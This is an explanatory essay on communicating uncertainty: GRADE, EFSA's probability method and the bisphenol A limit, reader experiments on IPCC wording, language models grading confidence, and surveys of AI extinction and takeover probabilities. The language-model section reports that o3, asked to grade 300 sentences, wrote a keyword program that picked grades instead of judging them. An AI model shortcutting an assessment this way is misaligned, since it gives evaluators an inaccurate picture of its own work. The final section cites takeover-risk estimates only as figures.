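In 2025 Gordon Guyatt and other leading members of the GRADE group published Core GRADE, a simplified version, in seven articles. In the introductory article, *Why Core GRADE is needed*, Guyatt (2025) concedes that 20 years of papers had left users with guidance that was out of date and poorly organised. Some of the new rules address the criticisms. Reviewers now compare the interval with a stated threshold, as in the pneumonia example, which should improve the poor agreement on imprecision. They also compare the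 results of sound and flawed studies, so that a flaw lowers the grade only when there is some reason to think it matters. If there are plenty of sound studies and the two groups give similar results, reviewers use all the studies and do not lower the grade for bias. If the results differ, they use only the sound studies.

Others object to starting all observational studies at "low". *Core GRADE 4* defends this by arguing that hidden differences between patients are always possible. ROBINS-I, an alternative tool, counts those differences as part of the risk of bias instead. Guyatt and colleagues say that the final grades should be the same either way, and that research teams often misuse the first version of ROBINS-I.

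The new rules do not settle how many flaws make a study untrustworthy. A review of stomach-bleeding prevention treated a trial as at high risk of bias if it had one serious flaw. A review of red meat required two out of seven, and a review of antipsychotic drugs and fractures required three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues doubt that anyone can find the right number, because it depends on how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias: "We do not know the answer and are unlikely ever to know." They consider a threshold of one or two flaws reasonable and anything higher questionable, which would include the three used in the antipsychotic review. They ask every team to state and explain its threshold.

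## European food safety: putting every doubt into the probability

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Union on risks in food. In *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), it tells its experts to express the combined effect of as many uncertainties as possible as a probability. Anything they leave out becomes a condition on the result. In GRADE, by contrast, doubts about medical evidence go into a separate grade, expressed in words with no numbers attached. EFSA's approach is close to the Bayesian view that a good probability already includes the doubt, except that EFSA also accepts a range of probabilities and asks for a list of what the figure covers.

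The rule applies to every EFSA assessment, but routine ones need little extra work because standard procedures already allow for some uncertainties. For example, a standard safety factor of 100 often covers differences between animals and people and among people. Experts who follow a standard procedure only have to check for uncertainties it does not cover, such as those from a badly reported study.

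### From a list of doubts to a probability

When there is no standard procedure, the method runs roughly as follows.

1. The experts list the sources of uncertainty in their data and in their methods, including the choice of model.
2. They define the question so exactly that some study could in principle answer it. "Is exposure high?" fails this test, but "Is average exposure above 10 mg per kg of body weight a day?" passes.
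3. They decide whether to judge all the doubts at once or in groups. Judging them at once is quicker, but Benford and colleagues recommend treating the largest ones separately, because calculation combines doubts more reliably than intuition does.
4. They use data where they can, and otherwise give their own probabilities after some training. EFSA publishes their names and reasoning but not who said what.
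5. They combine the groups, then adjust the result for any smaller doubts they had set aside.
6. They describe whatever they could not quantify.

Experts who cannot give an exact probability may say "less than 5%", meaning that with more time they would arrive at a figure in that range. Defenders of imprecise probability would also accept a range that more time could not narrow.

Ranges also make some calculations safer. Suppose the experts put the chance that a food contains more than 10 mg/kg of a chemical at less than 10%, and the chance that people eat more than 0.2 kg of the food a day at less than 5%. Intake of the chemical can exceed 2 mg a day only if at least one of these happens, so the chance of exceeding 2 mg is below 10% + 5% = 15%. This limit holds even if the two events are connected, unlike the multiplication in the reactor study's fault trees.

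### Why EFSA distrusts words

A companion document, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), gives three reasons for expressing uncertainty in numbers rather than words. Phrases such as "low uncertainty" are ambiguous. They also tend to carry value judgments that belong to the officials who make the decisions. For example, an expert who calls a risk "negligible" has decided that nobody needs to act on it. Finally, many decisions compare two quantities, such as the dose people receive and the dose that does harm, and verbal descriptions are hard to use in such comparisons.

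EFSA allows a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, adapted from the climate panel's but with ranges that do not overlap. "Likely" means 66% to 90%, and writers must print the range in brackets each time. Experts may also rate individual doubts as high or low while they work, but they may combine those ratings by a fixed rule only if they can justify that rule. GRADE's practice of subtracting a level or two for each serious flaw would need such a justification.

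Sometimes the law requires a plain answer, such as "safe". Experts may give one if they and the officials have agreed beforehand what probability counts as practical certainty. If the evidence does not support that probability, they report that they cannot reach a conclusion.

*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) divides EFSA's readers into entry, informed and technical levels. The scientists write for technical readers, and EFSA's communications staff write for the other two levels. The guidance gives separate advice for each level on how to present each expression of uncertainty, such as a probability or a range. Hart and colleagues based this advice on published research and two EFSA studies, and used their own judgment where evidence was missing.

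### Doubts that resist a number

Some experts object that they know too little about certain doubts to quantify them honestly. EFSA tested a draft of the guidance for a year, and every panel and unit used it at least once. Many of the concerns they raised were about the role of expert judgment.

Benford and colleagues answer that judgment is part of every assessment, even one with good data, because somebody has to choose and interpret the data. Experts who find their figure too precise should give a wider range. To give a probability, they need only a well-defined question and some relevant evidence. If they still cannot include a doubt, they must say where it arises, why they could not quantify it and what they have assumed about it. The probability then holds only under that assumption.

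Experts who leave a doubt out of the probability may not call it "minor" or "unlikely" to matter. An expert who can say that knows something about the doubt's size and should include it in the probability, at least roughly. Experts who cannot rule out any probability from 0% to 100% should report the answer as "inconclusive".

This rule is useful because it stops experts from admitting a doubt and dismissing it in the same sentence. It works less well when the doubt they leave out of the probability is the largest one. The UK climate projections also depended on a condition, that the models shared no important errors, and a planner could do little with that condition without knowing how likely it was to be true. An official given such a condition has to guess how likely it is, despite knowing less than the experts who declined to estimate it.

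EFSA's probabilities also exclude dangers that nobody has thought of. Parker and Risbey want experts to judge whether such surprises are likely. Benford and colleagues think officials only need to remember that all science has this limit, and do not ask each report to repeat it.

### The bisphenol A assessment

Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, applied the method to bisphenol A, a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. They had to set a tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable harm. Assessors usually find the harmful effect that appears at the lowest dose in animals, estimate that dose cautiously, and divide it by safety factors.

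The effect they chose was an increase in Th17 cells, a type of immune cell involved in inflammation, in young mice whose mothers had received the chemical. They estimated the *benchmark dose*, the dose that raises the share of these cells by a set amount, and converted it to a human equivalent. The lower end of the 90% interval was 8.2 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight per day. Considering only statistical uncertainty, there was about a 5% chance that the benchmark dose for this effect was below that level.

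Most of the doubt lay outside the statistics. Many of the studies were of unusual kinds, and some effects that the team could not model might occur at even lower doses. The experts therefore sorted the possible effects into 21 groups and asked two questions about each:

- What is the chance that the group contains at least one effect that really occurs in animals and would be relevant and harmful to people?
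- If it does, what is the lowest benchmark dose among those effects?

All 16 experts answered for the two most influential groups, both of which concerned the immune system. Two or three specialists answered for each of the other groups.

To see how the answers combine, suppose (with invented figures) that one group has a 60% chance of containing a relevant effect, and that the benchmark dose would then have a 50% chance of being below 8.2. The chance that this group contains a relevant effect with a benchmark dose below 8.2 is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. If the figure for a second group is 20%, the chance for at least one of the two is

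1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%

The real calculation did this for all 21 groups. Each expert then adjusted the result for the remaining doubts and anonymously submitted a lower and an upper probability. On average, the experts gave a 57% to 73% chance that the lowest benchmark dose was below 8.2.

Lambré and colleagues judged this high enough to call for an extra safety factor. They chose 2, so that the lowest benchmark dose would be equally likely to lie above or below the reduced figure of 4.1. Together with the usual factors of 2.5 and 10, this gave

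8.2 / (2.5 × 10 × 2) ≈ 0.2 nanograms per kilogram per day

Without the extra factor, the limit would have been about 0.3.

By aiming for an even chance, the scientists decided how cautious to be. The statistical convention behind the 8.2 is much stricter, allowing only a 5% chance of an error in the dangerous direction. Under EFSA's own rules, scientists describe the uncertainty and officials decide what to do about it, but here the scientists did both.

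They also had to judge whether bisphenol A damages DNA directly, because that could have ruled out setting a daily limit. They concluded that direct damage was "Unlikely to Very Unlikely" and set the limit. On EFSA's scale, those words mean a probability between 5% and 33%. The opinion's abstract gives only the words, and few readers would guess that they allow a chance as high as one in three.

### What the probability left out

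An increase in Th17 cells is an *intermediate endpoint*, a change that may lead to illness. The experts could express doubt about its relevance to people when they answered the first question. But the dose that causes illness may differ from the dose that changes the cells, which might require another factor. Lambré and colleagues did not quantify that factor because they lacked data and guidance. Leaving it out has the same effect on the limit as setting it to 1. They disclose the omission in their summary but not in the abstract, where they give the 57–73%.

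The abstract also describes that figure as the chance that "other health effects" occur at lower doses. In the summary, the figure covers every relevant effect, including the one on Th17 cells.

The probability had changed a good deal since the draft. In the draft released for public comment in December 2021, EFSA put the chance that no other effect was more sensitive than the one on Th17 cells at around 90%, added no extra factor, and set the limit at 0.04 nanograms. After the consultation, the panel reviewed its evidence, added two immunologists and required a larger increase in Th17 cells before counting it as an effect, which helped to raise the starting dose from 0.93 to 8.2 nanograms. The two probabilities are for different questions, so the change does not show that the experts reversed their view. Raising the starting dose also made it more likely that some effect would occur below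 it.

### A dispute over a factor of a thousand

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, known as BfR, set its own limit in 2023.

| Source of the limit | Nanograms per kg of body weight per day |
|---|---|
| EFSA, 2006 | 50,000 |
| EFSA, 2015 (temporary) | 4,000 |
| EFSA, 2021 draft | 0.04 |
| EFSA, 2023 | 0.2 |
| BfR, 2023 | 200 |

EFSA's 2006 limit for bisphenol A (BPA) is 250,000 times its 2023 limit. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, a paper on the work of Germany's Senate Commission on Food Safety, gives the difficulty of choosing suitable studies as one of the main reasons for such differences. EFSA's 2015 limit already included an extra factor of 6 for weak data, according to the *BPA supplementary statement* (2026) from the UK's Committee on Toxicity (COT).

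In its *Draft opinion on bisphenol A*, BfR objected that there was no evidence that the extra Th17 cells had harmed the mice, and questioned whether the finding applied to people. After EFSA published its final opinion, BfR still listed the choice of this effect first among its objections.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which deals with bisphenol A because it can leach from packaging into medicines, also rejected the new limit. In a joint report with EFSA, EMA (2023) accepted that Th17 cells increased in mice but wanted direct evidence that the increase leads to disease. It noted that a large American research programme had found no harm to the immune system at low doses. EFSA replied that the programme had not examined Th17 cells in mice. It agreed that these cells do not directly cause the most familiar type of allergy, but cited their role in asthma and psoriasis and said its experts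 had quantified the probability of a link.

That last point was unlikely to persuade EMA, because the experts' probability summarises their reading of the studies and adds no new evidence. EMA also applied a different standard of proof, which required showing that a causal link existed, not just that it was probable. The two agencies concluded that they could not agree because their purposes, methods and definitions of harm differed. COT reported that EMA and BfR also disputed the uncertainty analysis.

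The choice between the limits matters far more than the factor of 2 from the analysis. BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* estimates adults' daily intake at 130 to 410 nanograms per kilogram, based on older exposure data. That is at least 650 times EFSA's limit, and would still be hundreds of times too high if the limit were doubled. The same intake is between about two-thirds of BfR's limit and twice that limit, so under BfR's limit better exposure data could decide whether there is a problem.

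### Easier or harder to see?

Within EFSA, the method made disagreement easier to find. Lambré and colleagues repeated the calculation, leaving out one group at a time, and found that the result at low doses depended mostly on allergic lung inflammation, followed by the group that included Th17 cells. They also reported that the experts differed substantially on both. A single grade of "low confidence" would not have shown which groups mattered most or that the experts disagreed about them.

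The headline figure of "57% to 73%" is much less informative. Its ends are averages, though it looks like the full range of expert opinion. It would have been the same if half of the experts had answered 30% to 46% and the other half 84% to 100%. Lambré and colleagues warn in their summary that individual answers covered a wider range, but the abstract omits this too.

EFSA's probability also reflects only the views of the people it asked. The principles behind the guidance allow for this, since they treat uncertainty as personal to the assessors, with no single true value. Sixteen toxicologists from EMA and BfR might have answered the same questions very differently. An official who read only EFSA's probability would not have known that two other public bodies rejected the change in mouse cells as a sound basis for a limit. The joint report with EMA shows this clearly and contains no probabilities.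 EU law required the agencies to publish it once they failed to agree.

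## Experiments on how readers understand confidence statements

EFSA requires its writers to print a range of probabilities beside words such as "likely". The IPCC mostly puts its ranges in a separate table, and psychologists have tested whether its readers would understand these words better if the ranges were printed beside them.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each person read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability the authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could open the official table whenever they liked, and the rest saw a range printed beside each word.

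A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, although the panel defines it as more than 90%. Giving readers a table of the official ranges helped only a little. When readers gave the lowest and highest probabilities that "very likely" could mean, both fell within the official range for just 6% of those with the table and 3% of those without it. Printing the ranges in the sentences helped more.

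| Term | Official meaning | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the ranges, the typical reader interpreted "very likely" almost as intended but took both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean 33%. A town that would pay for a flood barrier at any risk above 20% might then build one against a flood that the panel considers very unlikely.

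Some of the sentences were hard to follow, such as one that called it very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so clumsy wording is probably not the main cause.

Readers also interpreted "likely" more narrowly when the printed range was narrower. When the sentence gave the word a range only 10 points wide, their own ranges were typically 19 points wide, compared with 32 for people who saw the official range. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggest that authors narrow the range where the evidence allows, as in "likely (80%–90%)". Readers could then learn something about the state of the evidence from the width of the range, without a separate grade.

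### The same test in 24 countries

The researchers later repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the results from almost 11,000 valid responses. One group had the official table, and the other saw the range in every sentence. The table below shows how many of each group's best estimates fell within the official range.

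| Term | With the official table | With the range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

Averaged over the four terms, the share rose from 27% to 40%. FERN's news item on the study, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, reports the same figures. In every sample, readers placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that readers took "very unlikely" to mean 41% on average.

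Even when the sentence included "greater than 90%", 63% of the estimates for "very likely" fell outside that range. It seems unlikely that so many people misunderstood the number. One of the researchers said that people's opinions influenced their answers, so some may have reported how probable they themselves found the claim. If so, some of the estimates outside the range reflect disagreement with the panel, which better wording would not remove. The scoring also counts an answer of 89% as a miss, the same as an answer of 50%.

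Another approach is to change the definitions to match how readers understand the terms. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) took the meanings that about 340 Americans gave the four terms when they appeared without a sentence around them, and set new boundaries where the answers for neighbouring terms crossed. They then used these boundaries to rescore the estimates of about 170 British and 200 Australian readers from the international survey.

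| Definitions | "Likely" | "Very likely" | British estimates that fit | Australian estimates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | above 66% | above 90% | 27% | 25% |
| New (the better of two versions) | 40–75% | 75–100% | 50% | 45% |

With the new table, "very likely" fits more people's answers partly because it covers a range two and a half times as wide. An event with a 40% chance would also count as "likely", even though it will probably not happen. The British and Australian readers had seen the official table, so the rescoring does not show how they would have answered with the new one.

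*How the UN’s language around climate change risks is ‘eroding’ public trust* (2025) reports that in a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents, some of the panel's terms made people think that scientists were divided or that their predictions were implausible.

### What it costs to admit uncertainty

Many scientists and officials fear that people will trust them less if they admit to uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested this. In the first, some participants read only that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other versions of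 the text were about India's tigers or global warming.

The researchers then pooled the results of all four experiments. The table shows the effect of each addition, in standard deviations, compared with giving the figure alone.

| Added to the figure | How uncertain it seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A verbal hedge | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

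If the trust ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 54% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the range would trust the figure less than a randomly chosen person who saw no uncertainty. The chance would be about 65% for the verbal hedge, and 50% if there were no effect.

The stronger reaction to the hedge is partly reasonable. The range showed that the unemployment figure was probably within 5% of the truth, but "somewhat higher or lower" set no limit, so readers who imagined a larger error had no way to tell that they were overestimating it.

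In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, with no detectable effect on how uncertain the figure seemed. People noticed that there was a range but took little from its width, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. A board that saw "4% to 6%" for one chemical plant and "1% to 9%" for the other could compare them, but if it saw only one range, it might get much the same impression from either.

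The third experiment compared several formats. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make the figure seem more uncertain, so journalists who use the word to signal doubt may not be conveying it. A range with no central figure lowered trust by about a third of a standard deviation, but a central figure followed by a range had no detectable effect. This is a practical reason to print a best estimate even when the range matters more. The fourth experiment used migration statistics, a more divisive subject. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figure less overall but reacted to the stated uncertainty in the same way as everyone else.

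Van der Bles and colleagues also ran a test on the live BBC News website in October 2019. An article reported that UK unemployment had unexpectedly risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. Readers saw one of three versions at random: the plain figure, "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, those who saw the range found the figure slightly more uncertain (by 0.19 standard deviations). They trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as the others did.

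The range included the previous month's 3.8%, which cast some doubt on the article's main news, but trust in the BBC did not measurably fall. However, the volunteers already trusted the statisticians, rating them 5.28 out of 7 on average. The test also left out the kind of explicit hedge that had reduced trust the most online.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment with 10,519 people, which used a COVID-19 statistic. It again found that giving a range may slightly lower trust in the number but has no effect on trust in its source.

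Most of these figures describe the present, such as how many people are out of work. The results may differ for forecasts and risk estimates. An earlier review by van der Bles and colleagues describes studies in which environmental health risks were given as ranges. In one, most participants took a range as a sign of government honesty. In a similar follow-up, as many participants disagreed with this view as agreed, and about a third thought that the range made the government look less competent.

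### When nobody mentions the quality of the evidence

A range shows how far a figure might be off, but not how good the underlying studies are. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, tested labels that describe the quality of the evidence. They adapted a graphic from the medical journal *The Lancet* showing that eye protection reduced the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 from 16% to 5.5%. The original rated the certainty of this evidence as "low", in line with GRADE.

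In the first of two trials, 949 Americans saw the same percentages with the evidence labelled either "high" or "low". Those who saw "low" trusted the information less, by 0.39 standard deviations. They also thought eye protection was less effective and were less inclined to wear it. These answers did not depend on whether the label referred to the "quality" or the "certainty" of the evidence.

The second trial, with 1,191 people, added a group that saw no label. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

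| Label | Trust in the information | Perceived effectiveness | Intention to wear eye protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 4.68 | 4.65 | 3.72 |
| None | 4.48 | 4.45 | 3.55 |
| Low quality | 4.07 | 4.11 | 3.48 |

People who saw no label differed reliably on trust and effectiveness from those who saw "low" but not from those who saw "high". Schneider and colleagues conclude that people with no information about quality responded as if the evidence were good.

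This claim is somewhat stronger than the numbers justify. The group without a label was about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high". Its true distance from "high" could be anything from almost zero to about 0.4 points, and the upper end of that range is as large as its measured distance from "low". Schneider and colleagues offer another explanation, that people may assume evidence is of middling quality and react more strongly to bad news about it than to good.

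Under either explanation, leaving out the label made people trust the figures more than they would have if they had known the evidence was weak. This is the most direct experimental support for the complaint that a number alone doesn't show how much is known. A board that receives only "5%" for the new chemical plant may treat it almost as if it came from accident records. The trial tested the public's view of a health measure, though, and a board might be quicker to ask where its figure came from.

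The "low" label also made eye protection seem less effective, although the percentages were the same. A low GRADE rating allows for error in either direction, so these readers may have confused confidence in an estimate with the size of the effect. But their inference may have been reasonable, since flawed studies often exaggerate benefits.

This tempts public health officials to leave the label out, but Schneider and colleagues warn that doing so could mislead people and infringe on their autonomy. It is unclear how much including a "low" label would reduce protective behaviour. In the first trial, the "low" label reduced people's stated intention to wear eye protection by 0.18 standard deviations compared with "high", but in the second trial the labels had no detectable effect on intentions.

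### The few studies of officials and experts

Nearly all participants in these experiments were members of the public, but the main readers of most assessments are officials and experts.

Ho and colleagues applied their method to intelligence analysts, using 34 Canadians to set new definitions of probability phrases and 27 Britons to check them. The analysts rated how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100%, matched phrases such as "remote chance" and "almost certainly". Ho and colleagues report that the new definitions worked better than the official American and British ones, but 27 is a very small sample. If half of the British analysts had agreed with a definition, the true share among all such analysts could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%.

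The War College survey was larger but did not test official grades. Kause and colleagues surveyed the climate panel's own authors and found that expertise does not remove the problem. These scientists gave wider ranges for a term when they read it in one of the panel's sentences than when they saw it alone.

Experts may pay more attention to confidence statements than the public does. In Schneider and colleagues' first trial, the labels had a larger effect on people who were better with numbers. Schneider and colleagues also cite a finding that clinical guideline panels make strong recommendations more often when the evidence is of high quality. Those panels were making real decisions, but GRADE instructs them to do this, so the finding is weak evidence of how officials without such a rule would act.

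### Language models as readers

Many people now learn what is in a long report from a summary by a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots. The summary can drop a confidence grade or change it.

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) collected 8,094 sentences from the climate panel's latest assessment, each with a confidence grade. They removed the grades from 300 of them and asked various models to grade each one "low", "medium", "high" or "very high".

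| Who or what chose the grade | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Three college-educated people without climate expertise | 36% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% |
| A small model trained on the other graded sentences | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with online search | 89% |

The panel's reports are online with the grades included, so the search may often have found the original sentence. The 89% is therefore weak evidence that the model can judge climate research, but a reader of a summary does need the model to copy the right grade. Without search, a model has to guess from its training and the sentence's wording. When Lacombe and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 all 300 sentences at once, it wrote a short program that picked grades from key words, such as "medium" for sentences containing "suggest". The program was right 41% of the time.

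Most of the models chose grades that were too high on average, especially for sentences that the panel had graded "low" or "medium". Some of this was inevitable, because "low" was the bottom option and any wrong answer for a "low" sentence had to be too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was less than a tenth of a grade. More reasoning did not reliably help. A smaller Gemini model improved from 42% to 45% with a little reasoning, but with a moderate amount it fell to 36% and became more overconfident.

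*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models could turn numbers into suitable words. Each model received 100 simulated estimates of the same probability, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, for events ranging from floods to sightings of the northern lights. It chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The score ran from 0 to 1 and was higher when stronger words went with higher values.

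OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its choices were close to experts' definitions of the words. For certainty it scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", however widely the estimates were spread. Giving them the summary statistics directly did not help.

The test probably makes the models look worse at describing certainty than they are. The simulated estimates never varied much. When they centred on 50%, the most scattered set lay mostly between 36% and 64%, and the tightest between 47% and 53%. A careful person might call both "somewhat certain", but the scoring penalised models for leaving phrases unused. With a different measure of spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

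Still, the models' weakness resembles that of the people who found wider and narrower ranges for the unemployment figure about equally uncertain. A model summarising the engineers' reports on the two chemical plants might describe the 5% chance correctly but call both forecasts "somewhat certain". Neither paper tested summaries of whole assessments, and stronger models released since then may do better.

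## Probabilities of AI catastrophe

Some of the people who build language models think that future AI systems could kill everyone, and many of them have estimated the probability. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned and publicly warned of the danger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed the warning and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

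The estimate changed as news outlets repeated it. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), kept "more than 10%" but left out the decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, rounded it to 10% and added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that Axios did not report. Maxwell's summary also included Hubinger's view that current risks are low. A reader who saw only the CBS headline might have thought Hubinger was talking about today's chatbots.

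Axios points out that people inside an AI company can use "a 10% chance of catastrophe" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, while people outside hear it as they would a 10% chance that their plane will crash. The board of the chemical plant could similarly mistake an average of rival models' estimates for a rate based on past accidents.

Such probabilities come from individuals, from surveys of researchers, from forecasting tournaments and from models that multiply the chances of successive steps.

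### Personal estimates

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates of the probability of AI "doom" ranging from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It notes that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction and others to mean that humanity permanently loses power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quote several more estimates, and the estimates across these sources are answers to different questions.

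| Who | Estimate | Of what | Time span or condition reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | none |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | none |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | extinction | within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | extinction | none |
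| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

The condition on Williams's figure makes a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another researcher agrees with the 70% but thinks regulation would cut the risk to 5%, and gives regulation an 80% chance. That researcher's overall probability is

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5% = 18%

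Journalists would report 70% and 18%, although the two researchers agree about what happens without regulation. A minister deciding whether to regulate needs to know the risk without regulation (70%) and with it (5%). The 18% is of little use because it already includes a guess about what ministers will do. Similarly, the chance of an asteroid strike may be close to zero if engineers are sure to deflect the asteroid, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection.

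### The 2023 survey and the tournament

In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Half of the answers were 5% or lower, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%, which the median alone does not show.

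In the same survey, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). The lower figure, often quoted as "38%", is conditional on somebody developing AI that outperforms people at every task. A journalist could truthfully report that researchers put the risk at 5%, that they put it at 16%, or that more than a third of them put it at 10% or higher.

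The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) took more time over its answers. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The 169 participants tried to persuade one another, and the organisers rewarded good arguments as well as accuracy. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call it the best exercise of its kind, although they do not trust its results. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, it found:

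| Group | A quarter of answers were below | Median | A quarter of answers were above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | about 0% | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

The experts' median estimate was eight times the superforecasters', and few participants changed their minds after months of argument. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI risk. Many of their disagreements came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

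The form of the question may also have influenced the answers. Members of the public gave different probabilities when the question asked for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of a percentage. The two versions also included different examples of probabilities, so either change could be responsible. Such examples may have influenced the experts too, since their reading material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%.

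*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, scored participants on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did equally well overall. Their accuracy so far therefore gives no reason to prefer either estimate, 0.38% or 3%. Another post by the institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks.

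### Surveys in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 survey and the tournament are out of date because AI has advanced a great deal since then. A newer survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, covers 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in February 2026. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

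The question did not mention AI, so the answers could include the risk from nuclear war or a pandemic. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future run by AI as disempowerment if it still followed human preferences.

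A comment on the survey shows how far the choice of outcome can move the number. An AI safety researcher put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of what would follow: on average half of all people would die, and there would be a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years. Combining these figures gives

- takeover: 35%
- a given person dying because of a takeover: 0.35 × 50% ≈ 18%
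- extinction: 0.35 × 25% ≈ 9%

All three describe the same beliefs, and any of them could appear in a headline as the chance of "AI doom".

The choice of people matters at least as much. People who think the risk is small seldom make a career of preventing it, and the organisers say their sample probably leans towards concern. One critic guessed that those invited represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. An audience at a public event at Harvard was even more worried. Before the event, its median answer to an adapted version of the 2023 question fell in the 40–60% bracket. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives several likely reasons for the higher figure besides self-selection. The audience chose from brackets, while the researchers could write any number, and the new question included the word "unimpeded". AI had also progressed for more than two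 years between the surveys.

| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% |
| Harvard audience | adapted from the 2023 question | 40–60% |

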